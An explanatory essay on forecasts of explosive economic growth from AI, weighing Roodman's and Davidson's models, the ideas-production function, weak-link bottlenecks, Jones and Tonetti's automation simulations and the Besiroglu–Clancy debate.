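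The explanation has weaknesses too. The best-known models that include the fall in births, by Jones and by Oded Galor and David Weil, date from around 2000, when economists already knew that growth had been steady, and matching a known fact is easier than predicting it. The demographic transition also does more to explain why growth stopped accelerating than why it stayed near 2 percent. According to Roodman, American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. If new ideas depend on the number of people, income growth should have slowed as well, unless something offset the slower population growth, such as a rising share of people working in research.

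Roodman says that economists have no theory of steady growth as simple as their theory of acceleration. He therefore finds it hard to rule out that the steadiness is temporary, either a pause in the older acceleration or a transition to slowing growth. Davidson gives about 75 percent probability to the view that growth in population, and so in the number of researchers, produced the steady growth. Because population growth is now slowing, that view implies that growth will fall below its past rate unless AI takes over much of the work. The view therefore supports sceptics like Gordon mainly about a future without advanced AI.

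So the record counts substantially against dates like 2043, which come from extending a curve without considering whether the loop still works. It counts much less against a forecast that depends on AI replacing human labour, as Davidson's does. He put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time at over 30 percent, and the chance that explosive growth would then follow at over a third, which makes more than 10 percent overall. In an appendix he gives his actual overall estimate for 2100 as about 30 percent. His 2021 figure for the arrival of AI now looks low, but the history of American growth bears mainly on the chance that explosive growth would follow once such AI existed.

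### One step instead of a curve

The researcher Ben Garfinkel has suggested that growth may instead have risen only once, gradually between about 1500 and 1900, and been roughly steady before and after. Davidson discusses this reading of the history in detail. Most papers on very long-run growth also emphasise a structural change around the Industrial Revolution. In one by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, a fixed supply of land holds back a farming economy until technology is good enough for firms to switch to methods that need much less land.

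Roodman's results give this view some support. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and ran it forward, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though by then the data used to fit the model included the earlier surge. Since 1990, output has been at low percentiles. A smooth curve fitted to a single step would likewise be too low during the rise and too high after it.

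If growth stepped up only once, its steadiness since 1900 needs no further explanation, and the hockey stick can't be used to date a future acceleration. Growth could still step up again. Davidson suggests that farming probably brought an earlier step, around 10,000 BCE, and asks why there shouldn't be more.

The estimated chance of another step depends on whether you count by years or by doublings of world output. Two steps in 12,000 years would imply about a 1 percent chance of another before 2100. But by Roodman's figures, world output doubled about nine times between 10,000 BCE and 1820 and nearly seven times between 1820 and 2019. At 3 percent growth, it will double about three more times by 2100. Two steps in fifteen or sixteen doublings would put the chance at about a third. Two steps are far too few to show which way of counting is right, so the case for another has to rest on what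 AI can do.

### How good are the ancient figures?

Choosing between a curve and a step requires knowing how fast the world economy grew before 1500, and nobody knows this well. Roodman's starting figure for world output, in 10,000 BCE, is $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people times an assumed subsistence income of $400 each. The population figures come largely from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who admitted half-jokingly that they occasionally made numbers up.

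For dates between the few available income estimates, Roodman assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. Much of the early "output" series is therefore population data combined with a rough guess about income. The assumption makes average world income fall slightly between 1300 and 1400, when the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population, but historians think the survivors in Europe got richer.

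Roodman tested whether errors in the old figures would matter by lowering them all, the oldest by the most, and then raising them all. The median year for infinite output only moved from 2047 to 2050 in the first test and 2043 in the second. This isn't very reassuring, because moving the figures together keeps most of the pattern. Errors that differ from one century to the next are more worrying, since they could create a smooth acceleration or hide one. Davidson thinks the data are poor enough that growth could have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600, which would fit a single step much better than a curve.

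Davidson also refitted the model after dropping the oldest data. The model gives explosive growth by 2100 a better than even chance if the series starts in 1300 or earlier, but not if it starts in 1600. The forecast for this century therefore depends on estimates of medieval output, which are less certain than modern ones. Roodman uses margins of error of 100 percent for 10,000 BCE and 75 percent for the year 1, but only 5 percent for 1900 and 1 percent for 2000.

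## Why did great inventions leave growth at 2 percent, and would AI be different?

The hockey stick is a poor guide to when growth might accelerate, but AI could still accelerate it. Sceptics answer that electricity, engines and computers left growth at about 2 percent. In the essay that Conversable Economist quotes, Jones adds that many of these inventions also automated part of research by giving scientists better tools. This matters because people who expect AI to be different often point to its ability to help invent things. Jones gives the example of an ordinary desktop computer, which has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s but has not made anyone 100 million times more productive.

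*The Great Inflection* is a 2023 debate in the magazine Asterisk between the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy over whether this precedent would hold for AI that could do most or all human work. They define explosive growth as ten times the past century's rate, or about 20 percent a year, for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance that such AI would cause it at 65 percent. Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent, partly because, he said, neither electrification nor the computer age is visible on a chart of American growth.

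Great inventions may have raised growth even though it stayed near 2 percent. Syverson (2026) writes that earlier general-purpose technologies, the kind that spread through the whole economy, did speed up productivity growth, and Gordon's great wave is an example. Nobody knows how fast America would have grown without electricity, but Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, suggested that growth would have faded if the steam engine or electricity had been the last big idea. If so, the great inventions kept growth higher than it would have been without them, and AI might be the next in the series, keeping growth at 2 percent for another fifty years.

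### Ideas get harder to find

Why would an economy need a stream of great inventions just to keep growing at the same rate? Jones's answer is that each new idea takes more work than the last. Growth economists write this as:

new ideas per year = β × R^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of ideas already found, R is the number of researchers and β is a constant. The exponent λ is 1 if twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if new ones get harder because people find the easiest ideas first.

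Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, β × R^λ / A^(1−φ). This stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the top grows at λn, and the bottom grows at (1−φ) times the growth rate of ideas. So:

long-run growth rate = λn / (1−φ)

In the simplest version of the model, income per person also grows at this rate. In the long run, n can't exceed population growth, because researchers can't outnumber people.

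Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, take λ = 1 and φ = −2 from earlier research. With φ at −2, when the stock of ideas doubles, each researcher finds new ones at a quarter of the old rate. Since the stock is also twice as big, growing it by the same percentage takes eight times as many researchers. If population grows 1 percent a year, long-run growth is 1/(1+2), or about 0.33 percent a year. Income would then take about 200 years to double, compared with 35 years at 2 percent.

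Actual growth has been about six times that. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, explain the difference by dividing up the growth of American output per hour between 1950 and 2007:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More skilled and educated workers | 0.4 | 20% |
| A rising share of workers doing research, in all advanced countries | 1.2 | 58% |
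| Growing population | 0.4 | 21% |

Only the last of these can continue indefinitely. The number of researchers grew 4.2 percent a year, roughly four times as fast as the population, which can't continue once a large share of the workforce does research. Adults gained about a year of schooling per decade, but the gains slowed markedly for people born after 1950 and have stopped for the youngest. Without these two sources, growth would fall to about 0.4 percent, close to the 0.33 percent above.

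On this account, growth stayed at 2 percent because Americans put more and more effort into education and research, not because the economy naturally grows at that rate. Growth would slow once that effort stopped rising, but this could still be decades away, because China and India have over a third of the world's people and are only starting to contribute to research. China awarded almost no doctorates in science and engineering in 1978, but by 2010 it awarded 25 percent more than the United States.

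But this account doesn't explain why research effort rose at almost exactly the pace needed to keep growth steady for so long. Fernald and Jones also assume steady growth and calculate φ from it, so their figures are not independent evidence that ideas are getting harder to find.

Direct measures of research are better evidence, but they conflict. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) quotes a finding by Bloom and colleagues that American research productivity halves every 13 years. But according to the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, Fort and colleagues studied individual firms and found that they get, if anything, more ideas per dollar of research than before, and turn them into growth about as well as ever. If that is right, something else is slowing all firms at once, and AI that makes research cheaper may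 not fix the problem.

Even if ideas are getting harder to find, AI could still speed up growth by adding researchers. With λ = 1 and φ = −2, research effort has to grow three times as fast as ideas, so 2 percent growth needs 6 percent more research every year and 10 percent growth needs 30 percent more. No country can expand its human workforce that fast for long. Computing can expand much faster, and Besiroglu notes that the amount used to train AI systems had been doubling every six months.

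He and Ege Erdil used Bloom and colleagues' estimates to argue that if AI could replace workers, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would not prevent a growth explosion. If machines did everything, doubling them would double output, including spending on research. By those estimates, doubling research eventually raises productivity by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25. Each doubling of the machines would then multiply output by about 2.5, leaving more to invest in the next doubling, so growth would keep accelerating.

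The Foundation for American Innovation objects that the 0.32 would probably fall towards zero as AI researchers multiplied. That may be right, but if doubling the machines alone doubles output, any figure above zero is enough for growth to accelerate in the all-machine economy. The fact that ideas get harder to find can explain why past inventions only sustained growth, but it is a weak reason to rule out faster growth once machines can do all the work.

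### Weak links

Machines may take a long time to reach that point, and until they do, the remaining human work could limit the pace of invention. Clancy illustrates this with a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which inventing new technology requires many tasks and none can be skipped. If machines did half the tasks instantly, the other half would still take as long as before. If the displaced researchers retrained for the remaining tasks, twice as many people could finish them in half the time.

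If machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, but each task also needs 1 percent more work than the year before, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2 percent. Automation can therefore continue for a century while growth stays steady. Growth becomes explosive in this model only if automation becomes much faster or covers every task.

Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". How much they matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If the price of one task falls 1 percent relative to another, people use σ percent more of it relative to the other. At σ = 0, they always use tasks in the same proportions. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and a task that gets cheaper takes a smaller share of spending.

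Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP. Output would be multiplied by:

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

They apply this to software, which is about 2 percent of GDP, and to cognitive work, which they assume is half of all labour and so about a third of GDP. The table shows the gain for several values of σ.

| σ | Infinite software | Infinite cognitive work |
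|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

They prefer σ = 0.3, which implies that unlimited thinking would make the country only about a fifth richer. (Their March 2026 draft gives 18 percent, but the formula gives 19.) The result depends heavily on σ. Their value matches the average in a survey of research on how easily machines replace labour, although other recent studies find 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that all these estimates are upper limits, because the estimates also capture firms handing whole tasks over to machines, which σ leaves out.

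They also point to computers' share of business income, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computers are everywhere. We would expect a falling share if σ is below 1, but we can't tell from it whether σ is 0.3 or 0.7.

The formula also leaves out what the displaced workers do next. If they moved into the remaining human jobs and doubled the output there, the same model with σ = 0.3 would give a gain of about 48 percent instead of 19. Spread over twenty years, that would add about 2 percentage points to annual growth, as much as the whole historical rate. Weak links therefore keep the gain finite, but it could still be large by the standards of the past century.

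### What happens as automation spreads

Jones and Tonetti also use weak links to explain past growth. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. But better machines only help much if they take on more of the work. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

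They then add the idea equation and simulate the future. Automation raises output, which pays for more research, which leads to more automation. They summarise the strength of this loop in a number called Φ, which is roughly:

Φ = (p + x/(1−σ)) / g

Here p is how fast people get better at the work they still do (0.5 percent a year), x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the growth of total output (3 percent). Growth eventually settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1 and explodes if Φ is above 1.

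In American business as a whole, x has been about 1.7 percent, which puts Φ just below 1. With that value, growth in the March 2026 draft rises very slowly, to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than if growth had never sped up. In the computer industry, x has been about 4 percent, which makes Φ about 2. If the whole economy behaved like that, growth would pass 6 percent by 2030, approach 10 percent by 2040 and explode shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always needed people.

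Newer figures are higher. In Jones's slides dated 1 May 2026, growth rises slowly to 3.0 percent if past patterns continue and reaches 13 percent in the fast case. He now calls the fast case "Moore's Law Everywhere," after the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post about the newer draft, gives 2040 as the date for 13 percent growth.

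Even in the slow case, growth doesn't stay at 2 percent forever. With Φ at 0.95, it would eventually settle at 19 percent a year. If 3 percent of tasks could never be automated, it would instead settle near 0.5 percent, the rate at which people themselves improve. But the paths look almost identical for the next 75 years, so we couldn't tell from several more decades of steady growth which one the economy was on.

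The weakest input is x. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks that each industry needs and estimate how automated they were in different decades. Its estimates for business as a whole rise from 33 percent of tasks automated in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called this the "weak link" in their results. If the true rate of automation is half of ChatGPT's estimate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

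### How critics reply

Some of the disagreement is about σ. If σ were 0.5 and the other numbers stayed the same, Φ would be 1.3, and growth would eventually explode even at the historical pace of automation. Bayesian Investor thinks σ will soon stop mattering much, because the remaining weak links will be things such as energy rather than human labour. He expects robots to match people at general physical work around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, expect people to keep comforting dementia patients and rewiring old buildings for several decades.

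The pace of automation is a bigger dispute. Besiroglu argues that AI able to do three-quarters of all tasks could multiply output tenfold or even a hundredfold. Weak links reduce that gain but don't eliminate it. If people do all the work at first, and machines then become infinitely good at three-quarters of the tasks while everyone moves to the rest, output rises about sevenfold when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3. Spread over a century, that adds about 2 percent a year to growth, but over twenty years it adds about 10 percent a year.

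Clancy replies that something similar has already happened, and growth stayed at 2 percent. Machines took over the work of dockers, assembly workers and human "computers", and the workers moved to other jobs. Firms could build as many of those machines as they liked, and rising wages gave them more and more reason to automate the remaining work.

Besiroglu argues that each earlier machine replaced a small piece of production, and that firms had to redesign everything around it. A system that could do whatever a person does would fit into existing workplaces and take over many tasks at once. This seems the best reason to think AI might raise growth above 2 percent, although it assumes the kind of system that is hardest to build.

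Clancy also expects a "billion little bottlenecks" even with very capable AI. Crops take time to grow, new drugs need clinical trials, many professions require a licence, and audiences like to watch human performers. Besiroglu thinks money and intelligence could get around many of these bottlenecks, for instance by launching dozens of rocket designs at once instead of one a year. He is probably right about rockets, but it is less clear that the same approach works for planning permission. Clancy's argument depends on the combined effect of all the bottlenecks.

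Other critics object to using past data at all. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) points out that Jones and Tonetti fit their model to decades when AI could do very little. AI might raise λ by helping researchers choose better experiments, or φ by helping them combine earlier discoveries. Firms would also aim their research at the most costly bottlenecks, but in the model, new ideas improve machines at every task at once. Because the model has only one stock of ideas, it can't represent AI that mainly speeds up work on AI.

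Jones leans towards expecting growth to accelerate. In his 2025 talk he said that a career spent studying the 2 percent line ought to bias him towards the pessimistic view, but that he found the case for faster growth over the next 25 years persuasive, if not the next five. He described staying on the 2 percent line as the "worst case scenario". In the 2026 essay, he expects weak links to delay most of the gains until machines can do the vast majority of the work.
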